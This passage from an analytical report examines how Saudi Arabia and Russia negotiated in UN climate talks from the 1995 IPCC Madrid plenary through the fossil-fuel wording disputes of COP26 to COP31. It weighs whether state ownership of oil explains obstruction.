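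The other members put up with this partly because they benefited. OPEC supplied experienced lawyers and negotiators. Saudi resistance also kept the pressure to cut emissions on developed countries, which many governments without oil preferred. But at COP1 in 1995, India led a "Green Group" of developing countries, without OPEC, that joined the EU in supporting the mandate to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol. The United States and OPEC were then the main holdouts, and the US delegation eventually accepted a compromise.

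### Keeping energy and "carbon" out of the texts

Saudi negotiators have long argued that the Convention is "not an energy treaty". In the Kyoto talks, Saudi Arabia, Iran and other OPEC members opposed any reference to taxes on oil, energy or greenhouse gases. De Pryck and colleagues recount that in the Paris talks, Saudi Arabia and other exporters lobbied against every version of the long-term goal that contained the word "carbon", including "decarbonization" and "carbon neutrality". The word would have drawn attention to fossil fuels, while "emissions" also covers methane from rice fields.

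Saudi negotiators largely got the wording they wanted in the Paris Agreement. It mentions carbon only once, in connection with forests, and Depledge and colleagues attribute the absence of "net zero" to Saudi blocking. The substance partly survived, because governments agreed instead to seek a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century, which means nearly the same thing. Saudi Arabia was also among the last to resist the 1.5°C goal, but did not block the agreement over it.

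Such refusals are easy to recognise. The Climate Social Science Network's *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025) ranks 14 obstructive tactics from more to less overt, with vetoes of fossil-fuel references at the overt end. Other substantive moves are harder to judge. After Paris, Saudi Arabia insisted that national climate plans be "full scope", covering adaptation and finance as well as emission cuts. The Saudi delegation used "adaptation" to include an economy's adjustment to falling oil sales, so a plan could meet this demand while containing less about emissions. The demand sounds reasonable because many developing countries want help with adaptation.

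### Madrid, 1995: "discernible human influence"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Government delegates can therefore argue over single words, as they did for three days in Madrid in November 1995. According to Houghton, 177 delegates from 96 countries attended, along with 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organisations.

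The summary was to tell governments whether scientists could already detect a human effect on the climate. On the second day, the meeting slowed down as a small group led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait asked for more emphasis on uncertainty. The draft referred to "more convincing evidence" from studies comparing observed patterns of temperature change with those that models predicted. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "some preliminary evidence" instead, pointing out that the draft of the underlying chapter had used the word "preliminary". Their objection had some basis, since the United States and other governments had also found inconsistencies in that chapter. Every other speaker disagreed with them, and after an hour and a half the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence" and a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, which they later asked to have removed.

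The draft also contained the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Al-Sabban considered this much too strong. Delegates tried replacing "balance" with "weight" or "preponderance", and describing the influence as "appreciable", "detectable" or "measurable". Late in the debate the British delegate suggested "discernible", and the room applauded. The final sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

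Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the disputed chapter, had meanwhile arranged an after-hours meeting to resolve the objections. It lasted all night, but the Saudis did not attend. The next day Al-Sabban repeated the objections in plenary. *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, by Trenberth, another lead author, similarly describes Saudi Arabia and Kuwait staying away from small drafting groups and then repeatedly proposing amendments in the full meeting. On the last evening the interpreters left at about eight o'clock, and many delegates followed. The Saudis then objected that the meeting had no quorum, although the rules did not require one. They also objected that it no longer represented all nations, which was true by then.

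This is the strongest evidence of intent in the early record. If the delegation had wanted better wording, it would have gone to the meetings called to find it. It also helped to prolong the plenary past midnight, despite complaining that the plenary was unrepresentative. Missing one meeting could have an innocent explanation, but two scientists independently describe absences and new objections in plenary.

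The accounts disagree about who won. Houghton wrote that the meeting made no unsatisfactory compromises and improved the draft. Trenberth wrote that Houghton "panicked" and that in the final hours all the wording was the Saudis', despite overwhelming support for alternatives. Houghton was writing 13 years later to defend a meeting he had chaired, while Trenberth was angry about losing headings he had helped to write. Both may be partly right. The sentence on human influence survived with little damage, but delegates abandoned a longer summary for policymakers and a list of what was new since 1990, and replaced informative headings with bland ones. Santer told Chemnick that the Saudis lost, giving in when they faced the prospect of a footnote naming them as the only objectors. Houghton connected the footnote to a different sentence, so how the Saudis came to yield is less certain than the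 wording.

The full IPCC adopted the report in Rome that December. In 1996 the same dispute moved to the climate talks, where Saudi Arabia did better. OPEC members objected to a paragraph in a draft decision that would have made the report a basis for "urgent action". The exasperated chair called for a show of hands, and the parties dropped the paragraph even though more than 100 countries supported it and only 11 opposed it.

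Yet at COP2 in Geneva that year, ministers got around the same objectors by adopting a political declaration under a formula that Dessai describes as "consensus minus x". Opponents could file reservations but could not stop the conference from recognising the declaration. In 1992, the chair of the original talks had similarly declared the Convention adopted over some exporters' objections. The majority made no such effort on the IPCC's next two reports. The 2001 decision left out any reference to the report's "implications" and added one to "scientific uncertainties", and the 2007 decision was similarly bland. Depledge and colleagues report that parties then put less effort into securing strong endorsements.

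### Katowice, 2018: "welcome" or "note"

At the Paris conference in 2015, small island states persuaded governments to ask the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments met in South Korea in October 2018 to approve its summary. Saudi Arabia's main objection was to mentioning the Paris Agreement, although the Paris conference had requested the report. With Egypt, it also opposed a reference to countries' national climate plans, arguing that these were outside the report's agreed outline. The report's writers offered wording that avoided the official term for the plans, but both countries rejected it. After hours of deadlock, a senior IPCC official let the two record their opposition, and the summary referred to "nationally stated mitigation ambition". According to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, Saudi Arabia lifted its final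 hold on the document when it faced being named as the only country blocking it.

In December the report came before COP24 in Katowice, Poland, where a subsidiary body had a draft that only "noted" it. In UN usage, "welcoming" a report is warmer and can imply that governments endorse its contents. On 8 December the Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the body to welcome the report. The least developed countries, the EU, Norway, Canada and several Latin American and African countries agreed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia objected. According to the transcript in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), the American delegate said that the United States would accept the chair's draft but that accepting the report did not mean endorsing it.

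After talks on the floor, delegates considered welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts" instead. Many of the islands and their allies, which wanted to welcome the report itself, refused, so both sides had now declined a compromise. The body postponed the matter to 2019 under rule 16. A week later the conference agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion", thank the scientists and invite countries to use the report, according to the text quoted in Lethal Heating's *In the climate emergency we're in, slow success is no success*. The objectors had kept the conference from welcoming the findings, but the report remained approved and public, so the practical effect of the wording is hard to establish.

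Shasly blamed the islands. He told Hickman that everyone had agreed on the text in the negotiating room, and that anyone who disliked it should have objected there rather than in plenary. This is a fair procedural point, but Santer and Trenberth had complained of the same conduct by the Saudis in Madrid, where the Saudis stayed out of the small meetings and objected in front of everyone.

The four governments at Katowice all represented large oil-producing countries, but they did not have public ownership in common, because the American industry is private. The State Department gave a narrower reason for the American position, that the United States had not endorsed the report's findings. The Trump administration also planned to leave the Paris Agreement, so oil production alone cannot explain the American position.

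Saudi Arabia appears to have minded standing alone in both scientific disputes. It asked to withdraw the Madrid footnote, and it gave way in South Korea rather than be the only objector. This does not fit well with Depledge and colleagues' view that the country is unconcerned about its reputation. Perhaps it cares little about general criticism but does care about a written record of its isolation. In Katowice it had three partners, including the United States, and did not give way.

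### Saudi Arabia's own case

Saudi Arabia's defence starts from the treaty's text. Besides Article 4.8, Article 4.10 requires parties to consider countries whose economies are vulnerable to response measures, especially those dependent on fossil-fuel income. Article 3 refers to developing countries that would bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". Every party accepted these words when it joined, so on this view a delegation that raises them at each session is asking the others to do what they agreed to.

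Shasly also argued from fairness. Industrial countries had grown rich by burning fossil fuels, and he asked who should be allowed to use the limited room left for emissions. He said the 1.5°C report treated the future as everyone's joint problem, without any request that developed countries make room for others or any account of what the effort would cost poorer countries. He said oil pays for his country's food, education and medical care. Ramirez (2003), in *An OPEC Perspective*, made the same case for OPEC as a whole, arguing that its members were developing countries with growing populations, a volatile export and falling oil revenue per person. Shasly hoped Saudi Arabia would move away from fossil fuels, but wanted perhaps 15 to 30 years to do it.

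The strongest part of Saudi Arabia's case was that a climate treaty should limit emissions and leave countries free to choose how to meet the limits. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from oil, coal or a burning forest, and if engineers can capture the carbon, there is no climate reason to ban the fuel. Exporters also complained that rich countries taxed oil heavily while subsidising coal, which emits more carbon for the same energy. Saudi Arabia took a version of this complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2002. An analysis reproduced by Dessai supports the complaint, finding that ending coal subsidies and taxing fuels by their carbon content could both reduce emissions and soften the exporters' losses.

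These arguments justify hard bargaining, but only some of what the delegation did. The phrase "full consideration" does not promise compensation. If Saudi Arabia had objected only to singling out fuels, it could have accepted strict limits on total emissions, but it also resisted the 1.5°C goal and the evidence that would support such limits. Its preferred solution depends on carbon capture, and it opposed language about the practical limits of that technology.

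The claimed losses were uncertain too. In 2000 OPEC's secretary-general spoke of losses of tens of billions of dollars a year from the Kyoto Protocol. Dessai's analysis found that OPEC's model assumed high future oil demand and that countries would cut only carbon dioxide, although the protocol covered six gases. Most studies also predated rules that made the targets easier to meet, and OPEC could offset some losses by restricting supply. By 2004 four OPEC members, but not Saudi Arabia, had sent the UN an official national report on climate change, and only Iran's mentioned response measures.

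OPEC members also behaved differently from one another, though all had national oil companies. Dessai's interviewees considered Saudi Arabia the least constructive member and Iran perhaps the most. Indonesia, where petroleum exports were under 5% of GDP in 2003, wanted investment from the clean development mechanism. Petroleum exports were about 40% of GDP in both Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but farming made up 37% of Nigeria's economy compared with 5% of Saudi Arabia's, and Nigeria's national report concentrated on climate damage and adaptation. Ten interviews are weak evidence for ranking countries, and quieter members could benefit from Saudi objections without making their own. But if state ownership alone produced obstruction, these governments should have behaved more alike.

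## Russia's negotiating record before 2021

Russia's government also controls very large oil and gas producers, but before 2021 it traded its consent for concessions more often than it opposed the climate talks as a whole. De Pryck and colleagues, however, consider it a major obstructionist throughout. Its targets were weak, and in 2013 it blocked one negotiating body's work for a whole session. But it also brought the Kyoto Protocol into force by ratifying it, after finding out what other governments would give in return.

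### State and private producers

The Russian state owned only part of the oil and gas industry, and its share grew during the climate negotiations. When Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, the state held about 38% of Gazprom, the dominant gas producer, and all of Rosneft, then a medium-sized oil company. Private companies such as Yukos and Lukoil pumped most of the oil. The state raised its Gazprom holding to just over half in 2005. Rosneft grew by taking over most of Yukos and, in 2013, the private producer TNK-BP. By the end of 2020 the state's share of Rosneft had fallen to about 40%, still enough to control it. Lukoil and the gas producer Novatek remained private.

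Russia taxes state and private producers alike, and in 2012 and 2013 oil and gas brought in about half of federal revenue. The government therefore depended heavily on the industry for revenue, partly through companies it did not own. The state also owns Rosatom, which builds nuclear power plants. In its 2020 climate pledge, Russia counted nuclear projects in 12 countries as a contribution to cutting emissions, so a climate treaty could help one state company while hurting another.

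### What Russia gained from the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country a stock of allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and let countries sell any they did not need. Russia only had to keep its emissions for 2008 to 2012 at or below the 1990 level. Russia's carbon emissions fell 32% after the Soviet economy collapsed, according to *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*, so it could meet the target without any climate policy and have allowances left over. Carbon Market Watch (2013) put Russia's surplus at 5.8 billion tonnes, out of just over 13 billion for all countries. At an illustrative price of $5 a tonne, it would have been worth $29 billion. The surplus was also a public asset, but the treaty had created it, which gave the state a reason to want the treaty in force.

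Forests added to it, because governments let each country count a limited amount of the carbon its managed forests absorb. A compromise in July 2001 set Russia's limit at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and at COP7 in Marrakech that autumn the other governments raised the limit to 33 million tonnes, equivalent to 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

They had little choice, because by then they needed Russia's ratification. The protocol required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17.4%. If the United States had joined, the industrialised countries could have reached 82.6% without Russia. After the Bush administration rejected the protocol in March 2001, they could reach at most 46.6% without Russia. The American withdrawal also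 removed the largest likely buyer of Russia's surplus emission allowances. Russia now stood to gain less from the treaty, while other governments needed its ratification more, so it made sense for Russia to ask for something else in return.

Much of what Russia gained for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol came from the European Union, in talks on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU regarded Russia's low domestic gas price as a subsidy. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, called the protocol a "big, valuable card" for Russia and suggested that Russia raise the gas price by about 20% a year for five or six years, which would have multiplied it by 2.5 to 3. India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* reports that the deal reached in May only required the price to double by 2010. At the summit on 21 May, President Vladimir Putin promised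 to speed up ratification. Cheap gas helped Russian households and factories at Gazprom's expense, so on this point the government was not defending its own company's profits.

Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) found that domestic interest groups had little influence on the decision because the president had great autonomy in foreign policy. According to the paper, Putin delayed to clarify the costs and benefits and to win concessions in other negotiations. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, had warned that the protocol would condemn Russia to poverty. An EU commissioner, Günter Verheugen, told the German parliament that Russia's hostility was a tactic in the WTO talks. Illarionov may have been sincere, but his opposition could still have helped Russia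 win larger concessions in return for ratifying.

This was hard bargaining, because Russia ratified the treaty once it had better terms.

### Refusing a second Kyoto period

At COP17 in Durban in 2011, Russia refused to take on an emissions target for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020. Its delegate Alexander Bedritsky argued that a treaty without the main emitters could not solve global warming, according to the environmental group Bellona. The United States was outside the protocol, and China had no target under it. Japan, Canada and New Zealand also refused new targets. Japan produces very little oil or gas, so public ownership of fossil fuels is unlikely to be the reason all these countries refused.

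The refusal seems to have cost Russia money. Russian companies wanted to continue more than 150 projects in which foreign partners could earn credits for cutting emissions in Russia. FNI's *Russia's Post-Kyoto Climate Policy* described the decision as apparently unwise economically. A government that only wanted to maximise its income from the treaty might have stayed in.

### The gavel in Doha, 2012

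Russia still wanted its old surplus allowances to count. At COP18 in Doha, other governments feared that these would cancel out new cuts. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus argued that the rules should not penalise countries for doing better than their targets. The draft text let countries keep their surplus, but only those with second-period targets could use it, and they could buy only small amounts from one another. Carbon Market Watch noted that Russia would not be able to sell to any of them.

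Ukraine and Belarus, which had offered to take targets, faced a separate loss. If a country's target let its emissions grow, the amendment cut its new allowances to the level of its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. Korppoo (2013) pointed out in *Does Doha's decision treat transition economies unequally?* that this left the two countries no room for growth and made their commitments very different from what they had offered.

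Abdul Aziz and Raman (2012) report in *Developing countries unhappy over low ambition in Doha outcomes* that the Doha conference, due to end on Friday, 7 December, ran into Saturday. At 8 am that day the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah of Qatar, presented the draft decisions. At about 2:30 pm he invited comments in an informal plenary. Nobody spoke, and he took the silence as agreement. The formal session was then delayed for more than four hours because several developed countries had yet to consent in writing to their new targets. Rumours spread that Russia was unhappy, and its chief negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, talked at length with al-Attiyah and the secretariat.

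Wuppertal Institute's *Doha* reports that when the session resumed at about 7 pm, al-Attiyah gavelled through the key decisions within two minutes. Shamanov had raised his name plate. After the applause, he said he had also banged it on the table and found it hard to believe that al-Attiyah had not heard. Russia wanted a technical body to study the surplus and report a year later. Al-Attiyah thanked his "good friend from Russia" and promised to record the objection in the meeting's report.

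Abdul Aziz and Raman suggest that al-Attiyah may have missed the name plate in the noise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November* (2012) instead calls him "nimble" and implies that he acted on purpose. Al-Attiyah very probably knew from his conversation with Shamanov that Russia objected. Russia's silence that afternoon weakens its complaint a little, although the meeting was informal and Russia then raised its concerns with him directly.

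Even if Russia had won, it would have had few customers. Australia, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco announced at the closing session that they would not buy surplus allowances from the first period.

### The blocked agenda in Bonn, 2013

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine took their complaint to the next session, which opened in Bonn on 3 June 2013. The Subsidiary Body for Implementation, which prepares COP decisions on carrying out the treaties, had to adopt its agenda by consensus. The three countries proposed a new agenda item on how the parties make decisions. The EU replied that this body could not adopt rules of procedure for the whole conference. The chair, Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, suggested starting other work while delegates discussed the new item, but the three countries refused to begin without an agreed agenda.

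On 7 June the G77 offered to discuss the subject under an existing item on the organisation of meetings, and the EU offered a written assurance that the discussion would take place. China asked the chair to rule that work could begin. The argument over his ruling led to the show of hands in which most delegations abstained, and the dispute remained unresolved.

By 11 June the body had lost eight days. Chruszczow proposed dropping the separate agenda item, guaranteeing in the meeting's report that parties would discuss decision-making, and immediately setting up a negotiating group on it. The G77, the EU, the United States, Japan and others supported him, but Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected again. Singapore warned that if the three succeeded, every government would want to add items to every agenda. The G77 then asked Chruszczow to gavel the proposal through without consensus. Earth Negotiations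 Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 June 2013* (2013) quotes a negotiator who found this ironic, because a hasty gavel in Doha had started the dispute. Chruszczow declined, and the body did no substantive work that session.

Parties lost time to negotiate the budget and "loss and damage", the harm that poor countries suffer when they cannot adapt to climate change. Tuvalu compared the protest to "deliberately crashing a car to show that the seatbelts don't work". The setback was limited because the other subsidiary body used the free meeting time and made good progress on forests and agriculture.

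Most parties nevertheless considered the complaint valid, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013). Anna Korppoo, a specialist in Russian climate policy, gave the strongest reason, which was that the president in Doha had overridden a group of countries on a legally binding change to their own commitments. Korppoo also defended their rejection of Chruszczow's compromise, because the compromise kept the subject off the agenda itself and others could easily have sidelined the subject. But she thought Russia's history of blocking talks for political or economic gain made it hard for other governments to take the protest at face value. Campaigners in Climate Action Network's *In Hot Pursuit of the SBI* (2013) openly doubted that the three were sincere.

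The tactic was procedural and did real damage, but the evidence that Russia wanted to stop a climate agreement is weak. Russia kept to one subject and said what it wanted. Its demand also served its interests, because a stricter reading of consensus would have protected its ability to block decisions.

### The Paris pledge

Russia had much less bargaining power in the Paris negotiations. The Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016 without Russia, which accepted it only in October 2019, three and a half years after signing, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Russian Federation* (2019). In 2015 Russia proposed to limit its 2030 emissions to 70–75% of the 1990 level, and in November 2020 it settled on 70%.

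De Pryck and colleagues describe this as a pledge to bring emissions 70% *below* the 1990 level, which is a serious error. The decree behind the pledge, the President of the Russian Federation's *О сокращении выбросов парниковых газов* (2020) ("On the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions"), orders a reduction *to* 70% of that level. The confusion may come from the English version of the pledge, which uses both "to 70 percent" and "by up to 70 percent". The news site Energy Monitor reported that early reactions to the decree contained the same mistake. Russia's next pledge confirms that the target was a reduction to 70%. In it, the Russian Federation (2025) limited 2035 emissions to 65 to 67% of the 1990 level and called this more ambitious than before, which would make no sense if it had already promised a 70% cut.

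The 1990 figure in the table comes from the pledge and the 2018 figure from Enerdata's *Russia's first NDC targets 30% cut in GHG emissions over 1990-2030* (2020). Both subtract the carbon that forests and land absorb.

| | Net emissions, billion tonnes | Share of 1990 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 2018 | 1.6 | 52% |
| 2030 limit under the actual pledge | 2.17 | 70% |
| 2030 limit if Russia had pledged a 70% cut | 0.93 | 30% |

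Under its 2020 pledge, Russia could raise its net emissions by about 36% from 2018. A real 70% cut would have required it to reduce them by about 42%. Climate Action Tracker's *Climate Target Update Tracker* found that the pledge was weaker than Russia's own forecast of its emissions under existing policies. The pledge was also weaker than the 33% cut proposed in a draft government strategy.

The pledge also depends on counting as much forest absorption as possible. Russia later recalculated how much carbon its forests and other land absorb, and Climate Action Tracker reports that this alone effectively achieved the absorption Russia had planned for 2050. Russia can therefore move closer to its targets by changing its accounting, without burning less fuel.

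### Weighing the motives

Doubts about the harm from warming help explain why Russia treated the climate talks as a source of other benefits. Korppoo (2008), in *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime*, reported that many Russian scientists expected their country to gain from a warmer climate. Since its targets also cost it almost nothing, Russia was a bystander in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, with no strong reason to support or oppose a treaty. Other governments could therefore win its consent by offering those other benefits. But the doubts do not fully explain Russia's position, because by 2020 Russia acknowledged in its own pledge that it was warming 2.5 times as fast as the world average, with large-scale consequences, and still set a very weak target.

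Prestige also mattered to Russia. Henry and Sundstrom believe that Putin ratified the Kyoto Protocol partly to present Russia as a good member of the club of advanced countries. Ifri's *Russia and Global Climate Politics* also cites national pride and great-power status. This could explain why Russia reacted strongly to being ignored in Doha, even though it had little money left to gain.

The effect of state ownership is harder to assess. Russia became less cooperative as the state's share of the oil industry grew after 2004, but this timing is weak evidence for the ownership explanation because Russia's allowances also lost most of their value in those years and the largest emitters still had no Kyoto targets. Gazprom may even have made ratification more attractive, since gas emits less carbon than coal. fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* reported that gas was seen as crucial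 to Putin's decision.

Saudi Arabia's objections, which Russia joined at COP24, may also have made Russia look more cooperative than it was. Cooperating had required little of Russia, because none of its targets before 2021 obliged it to produce or burn less fuel than it already planned. That record is therefore a poor guide to how Russia would react when other governments tried to name oil and gas in a COP decision.

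## The dispute over naming fossil fuels, 2021 to 2026

Before COP26 in 2021, no COP decision had asked countries to use less of any particular fossil fuel. Governments named coal in Glasgow that year and all fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023. They have since failed three times to repeat or build on the Dubai wording. This dispute tested Saudi Arabia and Russia more directly than the Kyoto targets did, because it concerned the products they sell.

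| Conference | Wording in dispute | Main resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | "Phase-out" of coal power | India, China | "Phasedown" of coal power |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Phase-down of all fossil fuels | Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters | Glasgow's coal wording again |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | "Phase-out" of all fossil fuels | Saudi Arabia and other OPEC members, Russia | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels" |
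| COP29, Baku, 2024 | Repeating the Dubai phrase | Saudi Arabia and the Arab Group | No agreement |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | A roadmap for the transition | Arab Group, Like-Minded Developing Countries, Russia | A roadmap outside the formal talks |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | Any mention of fossil fuels | Saudi Arabia, other OPEC members, Russia | No cover decision |

### Coal first

India, an oil importer, was the first country to weaken the wording in public. In the closing plenary in Glasgow, its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked to change the "phase-out" of coal power to a "phase down". China had also wanted softer language. Small island states and Switzerland protested but let the change through, and the British conference president, Alok Sharma, apologised for how it had happened. The final text, which RELX's *COP30's Global 'Collective Effort'* quotes, called for countries to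 speed up the "phasedown of unabated coal power" and to end inefficient subsidies for fossil fuels. "Unabated" means without equipment to capture the carbon dioxide.

The episode doesn't clearly support the ownership explanation, even though India's government owns Coal India, which mines most of the country's coal. India also generates most of its electricity from coal and would have had reason to object even if private firms had mined all of it. It also had a fairness argument, since the draft singled out the fuel that poorer countries rely on and spared the oil and gas that richer ones burn.

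A year later in Sharm el-Sheikh, India proposed phasing down all fossil fuels. This suggests India had been bargaining in Glasgow over which fuels to name. About 80 countries supported the proposal, but Saudi Arabia and other exporters resisted it, and the Egyptian presidency never put it in a draft. The final text repeated the coal wording and added a reference to "low-emission" energy, which gas producers could read as including gas. The EU's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, had threatened to walk out rather than accept a bad result, but the EU stayed and accepted the text, which came with a new fund for loss and damage.

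### An oil-company chief presides in Dubai

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) chose Sultan Al Jaber to preside over COP28. He remained chief executive of ADNOC, the national oil company, and also chaired Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company. Shortly before the conference, journalists published leaked briefing papers that included talking points on ADNOC's business for his meetings with foreign governments. Al Jaber denied using them.

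More than 100 countries wanted the conference to call for a phase-out of fossil fuels. During the talks, OPEC's secretary-general wrote to members and their allies, urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. On 11 December Al Jaber's team released a draft listing actions that countries "could" take, including producing and consuming less fossil fuel. Island states, the EU and the United States called it far too weak. Two days later he presented a new version and declared it adopted within minutes. Nobody objected, but the small island states were still on their way into the room. Their spokesperson, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, then criticised the text but did not ask to reopen it.

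The decision called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), this was the first cover decision to include the phrase. The head of a national oil company had therefore presided over the strongest wording on fossil fuels the talks had produced. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the view that public ownership leads to obstruction, and it has at least three possible explanations.

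One explanation is that the UAE was protecting its reputation. It had invested heavily in hosting, and many people would have blamed a collapse on Al Jaber's other job. A president also has to get an agreement, even one that the same government might not seek as an ordinary party. If this is right, the UAE should have become less cooperative once it stopped hosting. A list from COP30 includes it among the opponents of the fossil-fuel roadmap, but the presidency put many countries on that list because of their bloc, and the UAE is in the Arab Group.

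A second explanation is that the text left exporters enough room to continue as before. It called for contributions "in a nationally determined manner". It referred only to energy systems, which left out plastics and other products made from oil. It listed carbon capture among the efforts countries could contribute to, and it recognised a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers took to mean gas. Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, said afterwards that the deal would not affect his country's ability to sell its oil.

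The third is that even strict wording would have placed little burden on the states that agreed to it, because the decision was not binding and carried no penalties. ADNOC kept its plan to raise production capacity to five million barrels a day by 2027.

All three probably contributed, but the last two cannot be the whole explanation. If the phrase had done Saudi Arabia no harm, the country would have had no reason to resist it at the next three conferences. It may have worried that a roadmap could add dates and intermediate steps, and that repeating the phrase would make it harder to dismiss as a single concession. The theory of Colgan and colleagues predicts this kind of resistance to even a weak agreement. The UAE had more to offset its losses from the phrase, because it also owned a renewables company that stood to gain from the same decision's goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity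 by 2030.

### Keeping the phrase out in Baku

Azerbaijan, the host of COP29, was another petrostate with a national oil company, SOCAR. The conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, had worked at SOCAR for many years before becoming ecology minister. President Ilham Aliyev told the opening session that oil and gas were a gift from God. Campaigners had secretly filmed the conference's chief executive, Elnur Soltanov, offering to help arrange a meeting about investment in SOCAR.

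Governments met in Baku mainly to agree on climate finance, but they also had to decide how to follow up the Dubai decision. A Saudi delegate speaking for the Arab Group told the conference that the group would accept no text targeting particular sectors, including fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Leak casts doubt on COP30's 'informal list' of fossil-fuel roadmap opponents* (2025) reports that countries could not agree to make the transition away from fossil fuels part of any existing or new UN process. Several supporters of the Dubai phrase rejected the last draft on the follow-up as too weak, and parties postponed the matter.

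The UAE and Azerbaijan had similar state ownership of oil, but the conferences they hosted produced opposite results on fossil fuels. The agendas may have mattered more than the hosts. The Dubai conference had to complete the first global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress towards the Paris goals, which gave supporters of naming fossil fuels an obvious place to do so. In Baku, negotiators spent most of their effort on finance.

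### The roadmap and the leaked list

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation just before COP30 opened in Belém in November 2025. The idea was not on the official agenda. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* recounts that 29 countries signed a letter demanding a fossil-fuel roadmap, and that press reports put the number of supporters above 80. One draft contained three options for including the roadmap, but later drafts dropped all three. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* reports that negotiators heard the roadmap was a red line for states such as Saudi Arabia and Russia.

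RELX blames the failure partly on petrostates and partly on large blocs that supported the roadmap, such as the EU, which made it a main aim only halfway through the conference. Supporters eventually accepted an offer from the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, to draw up the two roadmaps under his own authority.

Brazil's presidency told a closed meeting that consensus was impossible because there were "80 for and 80 against". Carbon Brief later obtained the presidency's informal list of 84 opponents. Officials had started it after a meeting attended by about 50 countries and then filled it out using the membership of negotiating blocs. It had serious errors:

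- It included all 42 of the least developed countries present in Belém. An adviser to the group's chair said that the group had never blocked a roadmap and that some members, including Nepal, supported one.
- Fourteen countries were also on the list of 85 supporters, among them Kiribati and Tuvalu, which belong both to the least developed countries and to the alliance of small island states.
- Three EU members, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary, were on both lists. The presidency had apparently taken earlier positions into account, and Hungary and the Czech Republic had reportedly resisted the EU's own climate targets.
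- Turkey said that its inclusion was wrong.

Removing the least developed countries would halve the list, but it would also remove some members of the Arab Group, such as Sudan and Yemen, and that group did oppose the roadmap. Carbon Brief found better evidence of opposition from the 39 countries in the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, because Earth Negotiations Bulletin had recorded both blocs resisting prescriptive language on fossil fuels throughout the conference. But a bloc's statement did not always match the positions of its largest members. The Guardian reported that China would not block a roadmap and that India did not object.

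The Tanzanian chair of the African Group told a closed meeting that all 54 members agreed with the Arab Group, but several members told the Guardian that this was untrue. Countries could also object to the roadmap without opposing the transition. Nigeria argued strongly against including the roadmap in the final decision but said in plenary only that each country should manage its own transition. Brandon Wu of the charity ActionAid USA argued that many African countries were uncomfortable with a roadmap that came without public finance.

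A count of obstructive states based on bloc statements would therefore include some governments that had said nothing and some that disagreed with their bloc. The inflated total also made Saudi Arabia and Russia look less isolated. Because decisions required consensus, a few determined objectors might have been enough to stop the roadmap, but the presidency could present the outcome as an even split between two large camps.

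The list is more informative about countries that were not listed as part of a bloc. Norway and Brazil, which both control large oil companies, are on the supporters' list, though neither belongs to the alliances whose members make up most of it. Russia, which has not belonged to any group since it invaded Ukraine, is among the opponents.

### Antalya, 2026

Turkey hosted COP31 and Australia led the negotiations, an unusual division of the presidency. The conference opened on 9 November 2026 and closed on 22 November, two days late. It was the longest COP so far and the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overarching agreement.

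Divisions deepened when the Turkish presidency released a revised draft that did not mention fossil fuels. According to a Reuters report in MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), Saudi Arabia insisted through the second week that the text not mention fossil fuels and that it promote carbon capture. The EU also hardened its position, and its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said on the Saturday that there would be a good deal or none. About 130 countries insisted, in a letter Germany helped to organise, that any deal mention the transition away from fossil fuels.

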